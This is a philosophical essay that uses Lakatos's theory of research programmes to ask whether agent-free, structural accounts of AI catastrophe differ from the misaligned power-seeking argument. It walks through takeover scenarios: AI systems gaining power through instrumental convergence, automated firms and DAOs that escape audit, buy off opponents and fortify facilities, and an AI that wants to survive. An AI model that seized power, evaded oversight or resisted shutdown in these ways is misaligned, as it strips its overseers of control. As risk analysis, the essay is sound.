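# AI Catastrophe Without a Misaligned Agent: The Same Research Programme or a Separate One

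## The agent-centred argument and the accounts that leave the agent out

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI brings about human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate people, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might build a powerful machine and give it a purpose that differs from what they really want. Most later arguments follow a similar pattern, in which people build a very capable AI system, the system pursues goals that its makers never intended, and it takes power away from them.

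Some accounts reach the same outcome without a misaligned agent. In these accounts, companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI systems because their competitors are doing so, and people lose control of the economy and the state even though each system may do more or less what its owner asks. Surveys of AI risk tend to group these accounts with the agent-centred argument. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies futures in which AI plays a part in the death of everyone, lists work on loss of control over AI systems and work on slow disempowerment together as related literature. This grouping may well be right, but checking it requires defining a few terms and stating the agent-centred argument precisely enough to show where it relies on a machine with the wrong goals.

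### Basic concepts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. An asteroid that killed everyone would be one. If humanity survives, whether an outcome qualifies depends mostly on whether the loss is permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would be horrible but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover. He did count a repressive world government that remained stable forever, even though its subjects would go on living.

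A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a grocer who has a system order her stock. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes this notion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and stresses that the system must act on a guess about the principal's wishes. Suppose the grocer wants apples. A system with a fixed goal of acquiring apples will place the same orders as one that is trying to work out what she wants, so nobody could tell them apart by their orders until she wants oranges instead. An intent-aligned system can also be bad at its job. If it buys far too much ice cream because it wrongly expects a heatwave, it has failed the grocer without being misaligned.

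A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals which the people it works for did not intend and would reject. In the grocer's shop, this might be a system that has learned to keep the shelves full whatever the consequences, and that secretly takes money from her savings to buy stock she has forbidden. Such a system is competent but pursues the wrong goal, and Carlsmith likens its behaviour to that of an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

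The agent-centred argument concerns one system and one principal. It leaves open what happens when a million shopkeepers each have a faithful system, and the systems bargain with, undercut and outpace one another. Structural accounts start with that case, and attribute catastrophe to incentives and interactions among many actors, regardless of who those actors are.

A unipolar world has one dominant actor, such as a company whose AI systems are so far ahead of all others that no government can refuse its demands. A multipolar world has many powerful actors and AI systems, such as a dozen states and companies with systems of similar strength.

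The distinction between unipolar and multipolar worlds does not match the distinction between misaligned-agent and structural accounts. Carlsmith allows for a catastrophe in which many misaligned systems of comparable ability compete and cooperate while humans have no part in it. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. Bostrom described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and locks in its own narrow values for the future. That world is unipolar, but its AI does what its principals want, and the catastrophe needs no structural cause. The category "no misaligned agent" is therefore broader than the structural accounts, because it also includes people who misuse an obedient system.

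### The agent-centred argument in six premises

The agent-centred argument is the case for catastrophe in which one or more misaligned agents gain power and humans lose it. Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and added to it in 2022. It sets the argument out as a chain, with each premise assuming the ones before it, and asks whether all of them will come true by 2070. In shortened form, with a note on where the misaligned agent appears:

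1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer real power (science, business and military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. *No misaligned agent.*
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. *No misaligned agent.*
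3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but look attractive enough to deploy anyway. *Misaligned agent, as a likely product.*
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them. *Misaligned agent, in action.*
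5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. *Misaligned agent, as the cause.*
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. *No agent in the wording, but "this" points back to the power-seeking in premise 5.*

Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 both express misalignment with the clause "because of problems with their objectives". If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage by faithfully carrying out their owners' rival strategies, premise 4 would not be satisfied and the argument would fail at that step, however bad the outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes misalignment at the same steps in its restatement of the argument, in which capable, misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals and this misaligned power-seeking leads to permanent disempowerment.

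The usual explanation for why a system with the wrong goal would seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any objective. A system that plans and has an accurate picture of its situation can notice this. If its objective is one that its makers did not intend, it has a reason to acquire power that they did not intend it to have. Carlsmith accepts that some misaligned systems are not dangerous in this way. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town when its designers meant it to supply two. This system is misaligned and harmful, but it is not trying to gain power and does not threaten the rest of the world.

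His practical example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two AI teams to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nonetheless learned to seize the blocks and lock them in place, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could reach them. This is modest evidence, because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the players did, and the trainers made no effort to discourage them from grabbing things. But it does show that AI players can learn to control resources even when training never rewards it directly.

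Competition is also part of this argument. Carlsmith expects that a safe system may cost more or perform worse than a risky one, a difference known as an alignment tax, and that cautious actors who accept this disadvantage will fall behind incautious ones. Here competition explains why somebody deploys a misaligned system, but the system still does the damage.

A structural account that treats competition as enough by itself could take over premises 1 and 2 almost unchanged, but it would have to drop premises 3, 4 and 5 or change them beyond recognition. Premise 6 would need more care, because Carlsmith restricts it to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. He allows that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, provided humanity chose it deliberately and with full knowledge. A slow handover consists of thousands of voluntary decisions, none of which is a decision to give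 up control, so it is not obvious whether it would count as imposed or chosen.

The bluntest current statement of the agent-centred argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, that a superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly every mental task) made this way would have goals nobody chose, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. They leave very little room for partial failures that people notice and correct, whereas Carlsmith's report allows for them. But in both works a system with the wrong goals is what kills or disempowers people, and neither argument reaches its conclusion without one.

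### Accounts without a misaligned agent

The accounts that leave the agent out have their own history, nearly as long as that of the modern agent-centred argument. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end suddenly, and also describes a slow ending, a "whimper", in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or even its core values. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is about multipolar traps, in which rivals competing over one thing can each get ahead by sacrificing some other value. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imagined economy in which firms with robot workers, algorithmic managers and algorithmic investors trade with one another until the economy has no connection to human purposes.

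A philosopher and a blogger had sketched the idea of structural risk before two political scientists, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, defined it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe were unhappy with sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to commit fraud. Accident risk is the possibility that a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risk is the possibility of harm from the environment in which people make decisions and the incentives they face. AI can change that environment so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices, and existing pressures can also lead people to build and use AI dangerously.

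The three differ in what would have to change to prevent the harm. If a fraudster had different motives, or no access to the tool, there would probably be no fraud. If the engineers had been more careful, the car might not have crashed. In a structural case, the risk would stay roughly the same even if any one agent changed course. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

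Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing the environment is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a nuclear attack if it could still strike back afterwards, which requires missiles and submarines that an enemy cannot find. AI that collects and analyses surveillance data much better might let the enemy find them. The threatened state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its weapons, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of such a war without anyone misusing the technology or anything malfunctioning, and the fighting itself might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. They offer the railways before the First World War as a historical parallel. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing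 decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start and widen a war that many of them saw as defensive.

The opposite direction, in which existing pressures shape AI, is easier to document. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

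The Uber case also shows a weakness in treating the scheme as a set of separate categories, because the crash was an accident that also had structural causes. Most failures will be a similar mixture. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, concedes in a footnote that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves call structure a perspective, which is more defensible. On that view, a misaligned agent that seized power would count as an accident, since its behaviour was unintended, and the structural perspective would draw attention to what pushed people to deploy it. The perspective would not by itself identify a separate route to catastrophe. None of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples ends in a permanent loss for humanity, although a large enough nuclear war might.

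Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single human or machine is the cause. It attributes the extinction to group processes that continue when individual members are disturbed and that do not depend on who carries out which step. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI harms, drops the assumption that such harms must come from a single misaligned system and includes a separate category for harm for which no one group is primarily accountable. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and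 colleagues, 2025) argues that steady progress in AI, without any coordinated power-seeking, could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and states as machines replace the people on whom those systems now depend.

These writers read one another's work. Critch's list of forerunners includes the ascended economy, structural risk and *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements. Its author, Yudkowsky, later co-wrote the bluntest version of the agent-centred argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite both Alexander's essay and Critch and Russell's taxonomy.

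A common ancestry does not settle whether the accounts that leave the agent out have a separate argument, and the writers disagree. Alexander thought that once automated corporations reached human-level intelligence, the familiar problem of giving an AI system the right goals would come back. On that view, his ascended economy slowly leads to the problem in the agent-centred argument. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process they describe, which suggests that they have a different problem in mind. Carlsmith knew of Critch's view that the field should concentrate on cases with many principals and many AI systems, but he disagreed only in a footnote, saying he would feel "substantially better" about the situation if people could solve the problem for one system and one principal.

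The disagreement is partly about how likely each story is and partly about whether the structural accounts, which describe catastrophe without a misaligned agent, are variants of the agent-centred argument or a different argument. In the philosopher Imre Lakatos's terms, the second question is whether the two belong to the same research programme, meaning a series of theories built around claims that their followers won't give up.

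## Three tests for whether two arguments form one research programme

Imre Lakatos set out his idea of a research programme in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume he edited with Alan Musgrave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his method as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and on a crude reading of him, scientists should drop a theory as soon as they make one of those observations. Lakatos pointed out that good scientists often keep the theory anyway. Astronomers knew for eighty-five years that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory before they accepted the mismatch as a refutation, and Lakatos wanted an account of science on which it was reasonable for them to wait.

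### Core, belt and heuristic

Lakatos's main example of a successful programme is Newtonian gravitation. Its hard core consists of Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity. When a planet turned up in the wrong place, Newtonians did not blame these laws. They looked for a mistake in the protective belt, which includes the measurements and the assumptions they had made about the planets. In 1694, for instance, records kept by John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. Newton told him how to reinterpret them and taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his data. Lakatos calls the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic.

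The positive heuristic is a rough plan of which problems to take up next. Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. This broke his own third law, under which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both orbit their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, let them spin, and finally let them pull on one another. No conflicting observation prompted the early steps. Newton must have known his first versions were false, and he knew roughly how he would replace them.

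Protecting the core could easily become an excuse for never admitting a mistake. Lakatos therefore requires each change in the belt to predict something new, and requires experiments to confirm some of these predictions occasionally. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if its followers only adjust it to fit results they already have. Even when a programme is degenerating, he thinks the only objective reason to reject it is a rival that explains its past successes and predicts more.

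Niels Bohr's model of the atom went through both phases. In 1913 Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits and gives off light when it jumps between them. This predicted the wavelengths that hydrogen emits, but the physicist Alfred Fowler had produced a series of lines, apparently from hydrogen, that the model did not allow. Bohr replied that the lines came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. He predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, and they did. Fowler then objected that the wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed. He now assumed that the nucleus and electron both circle their common centre of gravity, which replaces the electron's mass m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Fowler conceded that Bohr was right again.

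By the mid-1920s Bohr's programme was mostly accounting for results that experimenters had already found. When its formula for the light from two-atom molecules failed, his followers changed a term n² to n(n + 1), with no justification except that it fitted the data. Wave mechanics, a rival that began with Louis de Broglie in 1924, explained conditions that Bohr had simply assumed, led to a new experimental discovery, and replaced Bohr's programme.

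### A programme grafted onto one it contradicts

Bohr's model of the atom also contradicted the physics it grew out of. According to the well-confirmed electrodynamics of Maxwell and Lorentz, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate energy continuously, and the atom should collapse. Bohr postulated that the electron radiates only when it jumps between orbits, and he went ahead without being able to explain why. But he kept ordinary mechanics for the electron's motion within an orbit, and his correspondence principle, that quantum results should approach classical ones in the limit, helped him and others guess properties such as the brightness of spectral lines.

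Lakatos calls this a grafted programme, a new programme that grows on an older one although the two are inconsistent. Another of his examples is Copernicus's astronomy, which grew on Aristotle's physics. He distinguishes grafting from openly attacking the older theory, as William Prout's supporters did. Prout claimed in 1815 that all atomic weights are whole numbers, which could be true only if the chemistry of his day was wrong, and his supporters set out to overthrow that chemistry. Bohr did not plan to overthrow classical electrodynamics, and his programme would still have conflicted with it even if the plan had succeeded completely.

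When a new research programme conflicts with an older one, Lakatos recommends Newton's approach. Gravity contradicted the older view that bodies move only when something pushes them, and Newton developed his theory of gravity while also trying, unsuccessfully, to explain it by pushes. Lakatos rejects the attitude of Max Planck, who spent a decade trying without success to fit the new quantum ideas into the old theory, and that of some of Bohr's followers, who treated inconsistency as a basic feature of nature. The two programmes tend not to coexist for long, because as the new one gets stronger, its supporters try to replace the old one altogether.

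Two bodies of work can therefore contradict each other at the core and still share results, methods and people, so they may be neither one programme nor two unrelated ones.

### Why a shared conclusion is not enough

Lakatos's own definitions had a related problem. If a theory progresses whenever it predicts a new fact, a scientist can make it progress by attaching any unrelated prediction to it. For example, if someone adds to Newton's laws the claim that a certain lake contains eels, and eels are found there, the combined theory has predicted a new fact. Philosophers call this the tacking paradox. Lakatos answered that the parts of a programme must be connected more closely than claims merely joined by "and". He conceded that this was a kind of simplicity requirement that his other rules could not supply.

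Two arguments can also share a conclusion without forming one research programme. Suppose two engineers both report that a town's bridge will fall within ten years, one because the girders are rusting and the other because the river is washing away the gravel around the piers. Painting the girders would do nothing for the piers. Now suppose a third engineer thinks that heavier lorries will bring the bridge down because rusty girders can't carry them. She describes a different final event from the first engineer, but her reasoning also depends on the rust.

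Miscounting the arguments also distorts the estimate of risk. If rust has a 30% chance of bringing the bridge down and scour has an independent 20% chance, the chance that it falls is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. An official who mistook the two reports for versions of one argument might estimate only 30%. An official who added the lorry report as a third independent danger would count the rust twice.

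### The premise test, the evidence test and the guidance test

Lakatos's essay is about when it is rational to keep or drop a research programme, and it contains no procedure for deciding whether two arguments belong to the same one. But its ideas about the hard core, awkward observations and the positive heuristic each suggest a test.

The premise test is to assume that one argument's core claim is false and check whether the other argument's conclusion still follows. If it does, that suggests two programmes. If it doesn't, the second argument depends on the first one's core claim, which suggests one programme. For example, if the girders turn out to be sound, the scour argument still holds but the lorry argument fails.

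The supposition has to cover whatever supports each premise, as well as the stated premises. The third engineer might have written only that the bridge can no longer carry its rated load. Her report would not mention rust, but rust would still be the reason for her premise. It also helps to run the test in both directions. If lorries stayed light, the rust argument could still succeed, which makes the lorry argument a branch of the rust programme. The answer may also be a matter of degree. An argument whose conclusion drops from 30% likely to 3% likely has technically survived, but it is much weaker.

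The evidence test is whether observations that count against one argument also count against the other. If they generally do, that suggests one programme. If they leave the other argument unaffected or strengthen it, that suggests two. For example, a laboratory sample that showed good steel might cut the estimated chance of failure from rust from 30% to 5%. It would also lower the lorry engineer's estimate, but it would leave the chance of failure from scour at 20%.

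Here an observation hurts an argument if it makes the conclusion less likely, or if supporters need a new assumption to save it. Refutation would be too strict a standard, since a programme's supporters can nearly always adjust the belt. The observation must also bear on the core claims. A run of dry years would slow both the rust and the river, and a decision to replace the bridge next spring would make both reports pointless, but neither fact would show that rust and scour are the same problem.

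Lakatos notes that competing programmes often start out by addressing different phenomena. Newton's first optical model was about refraction and Christiaan Huygens's first wave model was about interference, and the two programmes came into open conflict only as they expanded. Separate evidence is a sign of two programmes, but they may still come into conflict later.

The guidance test compares the problems that supporters of each argument would work on next. It points to one programme if the problems match, and to two if each argument calls for work that the other gives no reason to do. The rust engineer would test more steel and study coatings, while the scour engineer would send divers to survey the riverbed. Lakatos gives a good reason to take such differences seriously. In a footnote, he considers a version of one programme that is mathematically equivalent to a version of its rival,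 and says that scientists should develop both because they can differ greatly in their power to lead to new discoveries. So two arguments might look like one programme when judged by their premises and evidence and still be worth pursuing separately.

Two arguments can call for the same precaution without belonging to one research programme. Closing the bridge would protect people from both dangers, but that does not give the two engineers a common research problem. Groups that work differently can also share a programme. Arnold Sommerfeld's group in Munich worked with concrete formulas while Bohr's group in Copenhagen was much more hesitant about language, yet Sommerfeld's calculation of elliptical orbits was the next step in Bohr's plan. Whether one group's plan has a place for the other's work therefore matters more than whether they are doing the same thing today.

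The tests give sensible answers on the physics. Newton's model with point-like planets and his later model with bulging ones both fail without the law of gravity, so they belong to the same programme. Bohr's atom and classical electrodynamics have conflicting premises, because Bohr's atom requires that circling electrons do not always radiate. The evidence also bears on them differently, because the stability of atoms was a difficulty for the classical theory and the starting point for Bohr's. But Bohr's group took a good deal of guidance from classical theory through the correspondence principle. Separate cores with partly shared guidance are roughly what one should expect when one programme is grafted onto another.

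### How widely to state the core

The premise test depends on which claim one supposes to be false, and this is where it is easiest to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse the danger from AI through an argument with only two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

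In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, Svarc writes the conclusion as the claim that AI systems will go on to destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions a misaligned agent. Cappelen and colleagues say they will not consider how AI would do this, but the examples they give include military weapons, an engineered virus and gradual economic disempowerment.

If these two premises were the core, every story in which powerful AI destroys humanity would belong to a single programme. The premise test would also become useless, because the core would already contain the conclusion. If the second premise were false, AI could become extremely powerful without destroying humanity, and that would seem to undermine a structural account as much as an agent-centred one. The test would therefore class the two accounts as one programme.

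The wording also covers more than the reasoning behind it. Cappelen and colleagues examine four "survival stories", or ways one of the premises might fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, humanity might survive because AI systems' goals keep them from destroying it, or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so. The last two stories are about the goals of AI systems. The main difficulty the paper raises for the third is that these goals will probably conflict with ours, since resources are scarce and people plan to control the systems. In a reply to their critics, they again defend the claim that AI systems will form conflicting goals.

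Detecting and disabling hostile systems would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe in which no system was hostile. The paper does describe AI development as a competitive race that no single player can stop, but it uses this to explain why a ban is unlikely. So its defence of the argument is mostly agent-centred, even if the two premises allow a broader reading.

The tests need a single definition of catastrophe for both arguments. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Some slow losses of human influence would end in such a world, so an account of one might look like a separate argument only because its author used a broader definition.

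Joining two claims with "or" can also make a core too wide. This is the tacking paradox with "or" in place of "and". "Misaligned agents or runaway competition will disempower humanity" covers nearly everyone's position, but it contains two cores because either half could be false without affecting the other.

It is also a mistake to put too much in the core. Carlsmith's version of the agent-centred argument sets a date of 2070 and a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that kills everyone. If all these details were core claims, the two works would belong to different programmes, and soon every author would have a separate one. A better test is whether an author could change a claim under pressure and still defend recognisably the same argument. Carlsmith could move his date to 2090 if progress slowed. He could not drop the claim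 that AI systems will seek power because of problems with their objectives, since three of his six premises depend on it. Dates, thresholds and the number of systems therefore belong in the protective belt.

Any such sorting is a reconstruction, because the people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe never declared a hard core. Lakatos had the same difficulty with scientists who died long before he invented the term. In his main text, Lakatos has Prout knowing about the many atomic weights that were not whole numbers and blaming them on impure samples. In a footnote, he admits that the real Prout denied there were any exceptions and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36 (it is about 35.45). Lakatos advises writing the reconstruction first, then comparing it with the history and criticising each in the light of the other. For AI risk, this means checking a proposed core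 against the claims that writers defend, and those they revise, when challenged. The check may not always give a clear result, since a core, according to Lakatos, takes shape slowly, by trial and error, and a young field may not have settled on one yet.

### Can the method apply to a young field of forecasts?

One could object that Lakatos designed his scheme for mature science and would have refused to apply it here. He did contrast mature science, which consists of research programmes, with an immature science of patched-up trial and error. He was scathing about Marxism and Freudianism, whose followers had a unified outlook but devised their explanations after the event, and he asked what new fact Marxism had predicted since 1917. Arguments about AI catastrophe are forecasts of something that has not happened, and nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction.

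Even in physics, it can be hard to judge how well a programme is doing. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, discusses Paul Feyerabend's complaint that supporters of a failing programme can always ask for more time, since Lakatos set no deadline. Branahl proposes a third category, stagnant, for valuable programmes that have no promising rival and lack experimental success because of outside limits, such as experiments that are too expensive or technically out of reach. Whether the agent-centred argument could ever count as stagnant would therefore depend partly on whether the structural accounts are its rivals, which is the question in dispute.

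The best reply to the objection is that the tests require only premises, observations that would bear on those premises, and some idea of the work that follows. A forecast can have all of these, so the tests don't require a verdict on whether anything is progressive. Engineers can likewise tell rust from scour while the bridge is still standing. If the tests come out as "two", the arguments have separate cores, but that doesn't make either one a mature science.

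I think this reply is strongest for the premise test and weakest for the guidance test.

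## Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, written out as an argument

All three tests apply to premises, but the best-known structural account is written as stories. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in 2021. He wrote it to supply the concrete extinction scenarios missing from his earlier case for studying settings with many people and many AI systems. He deliberately left out solutions, because bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. Turning his scenarios into an argument requires finding the steps they share and working out what each step depends on.

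### Robustness, agent-agnosticism and the control loop

Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does what. The people at the front choose the route and the people at the back follow, but they can change places along the way and the group will still arrive.

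A process can have one of these properties without the other. If only one walker knows where the restaurant is, the group can carry on without anyone else for a few minutes, but it depends on that walker. We can safely say that no single participant could stop a process only if it has both properties.

Critch points out that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, changing the whole group's mind is sometimes easier than persuading that friend to leave the group. He suspects that the same is true of some processes that lead to extinction. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company wouldn't stop such a process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies operate.

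When a process is robust, Critch thinks a control loop probably keeps it going. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up, so the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. Critch thinks competitive pressure works similarly in an economy. If one firm keeps its human managers, it loses business to firms that replaced theirs, and the economy as a whole goes on automating. One can therefore predict the trend without knowing which firm will move first. He warns against thinking of the pressure as an agent with wishes of its own.

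The restaurant example is misleading in one way, because the walkers all want dinner and a better suggestion could redirect them. Firms in a race may all dislike where it is heading and still carry on, because stopping alone is expensive. To stop, they would need an agreement they could enforce on one another. Critch also doesn't think all RAAPs are bad. For example, he admires organisations with very good safety records because much of their reliability comes from procedures and control loops of this kind.

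### The Production Web

Critch's main scenario is the Production Web. Version 1a starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and it replaces some chief executives. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind.

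The most automated firms can negotiate faster and close more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join up with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, a network that can supply everything it needs. One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

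At this stage people have little reason to complain, because they can buy plentiful goods very cheaply. But the firms are becoming impossible to oversee. Banks with human managers are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a trail of ordinary money to follow. Courts can't help, because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers and the goods are cheap. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing the wrong objectives, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, until people can no longer survive.

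Critch then changes the roles in the story. In version 1b, coding assistants replace engineers first, and software that takes over management comes later. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand more detailed reports. Regulation also fails, because some countries loosen their rules to attract the new firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would take a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

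Version 1d is much faster. A currency company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to launch decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that make deals and earn money for themselves. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company. They run anonymous news sites and give homeowners cars and sometimes houses to discourage them from opposing the new economy. When a DAO arranges for all nuclear powers to disarm, armed drones visit some of the leaders to encourage them to comply. In the second year, three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories that each build five more a day until their materials run out. With enough materials, one factory would become about sixty million (6¹⁰) in ten days. As in the other versions, the resources people need run out and humanity dies.

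Critch attributes the common ending to the competitive pressure to produce, which is the control loop in every version. The variants show what he means by robustness, but they are weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way, since he wrote all four and chose their endings. He also never varies the firms' real objectives, which are an opaque product of training in all four versions. A more demanding variant would test whether people still die when every firm does exactly what its shareholders want. Version 1d would need very little editing to become an example of the agent-centred argument, because its DAOs buy off opponents, shape the news and fortify territory.

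### Later retellings

In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling, the firms instead pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status that their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also more open. At best, people shut the web down and then go through decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the automated firms or die before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare humanity's dependence on the web to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

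Critch changed the story again in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In this version, robots gain legal rights because many people come to see them as friends or as a slave race. The robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and soon outnumber human consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farming disappears in one region after another, and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as unintentional because nobody set out to kill humanity, although the machines do kill some violent protesters. They put extinction by AI systems that intend to kill in a separate category, illustrated by a story about a social media system that wants to survive.

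The robots in the 2025 story are hard to classify as misaligned agents. Many of them have no principal, so they can't be pursuing goals that their principals would reject. But they do have interests of their own, and people die because the machine economy has no use for farmland. If people hadn't set the robots free first, the story would involve misaligned agents.

### Flash War

In Critch's other scenario, Flash War, two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In version 1b, people watch the systems' output and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, and again everyone dies.

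Critch attributes both outcomes to the practice of deterring major threats with major threats. He accepts that one could also call the war an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely, but he thinks the policy of retaliation is just as much a cause.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that each of the two systems has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm, and that a false alarm always leads to war. Over fifty years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It falls to about 39% if engineers halve the rate of false alarms, or if the rate stays the same but the people in charge ignore half of the alarms.

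Halving the chance of retaliation is realistic only if somebody can doubt the machine. So although the two versions have the same structure, they may not be equally dangerous, and agent-agnosticism here is a matter of degree.

Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story about war replaces the false alarm with hard-coded red lines. Leaders who want to look tough program their drone fleets to attack when a rival crosses a boundary. Each attack crosses another boundary and triggers another response. Leaders who try to reverse the policy look weak, and the drones keep fighting even as people die out. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional killing by states, under the legal doctrine that intent to kill one person carries over to others who die as a result. Most of the states' citizens did not want the war, so the classification is little help in working out how to prevent it.

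Flash War is the cleaner structural account, because its AI systems only need to make a mistake about a missile, and they can do that without having goals. But the danger comes from weapons and threats that people could set up with much simpler technology, so it is less obviously an argument about AI.

### The Production Web as premises

Critch and Russell summarise the Production Web in four steps. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it. Competition then leads institutions to hand control to AI systems, both to work faster and to deal with other fast institutions. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop. Once the automated firms can sustain one another, they have no production or consumption incentive to protect people, and they become harmful.

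The argument is easier to test in a longer form. Each premise below has a note on whether it depends on an AI system's goals:

1. AI systems will be able to do almost any job in a firm faster and more cheaply than people. *Does not depend on goals.*
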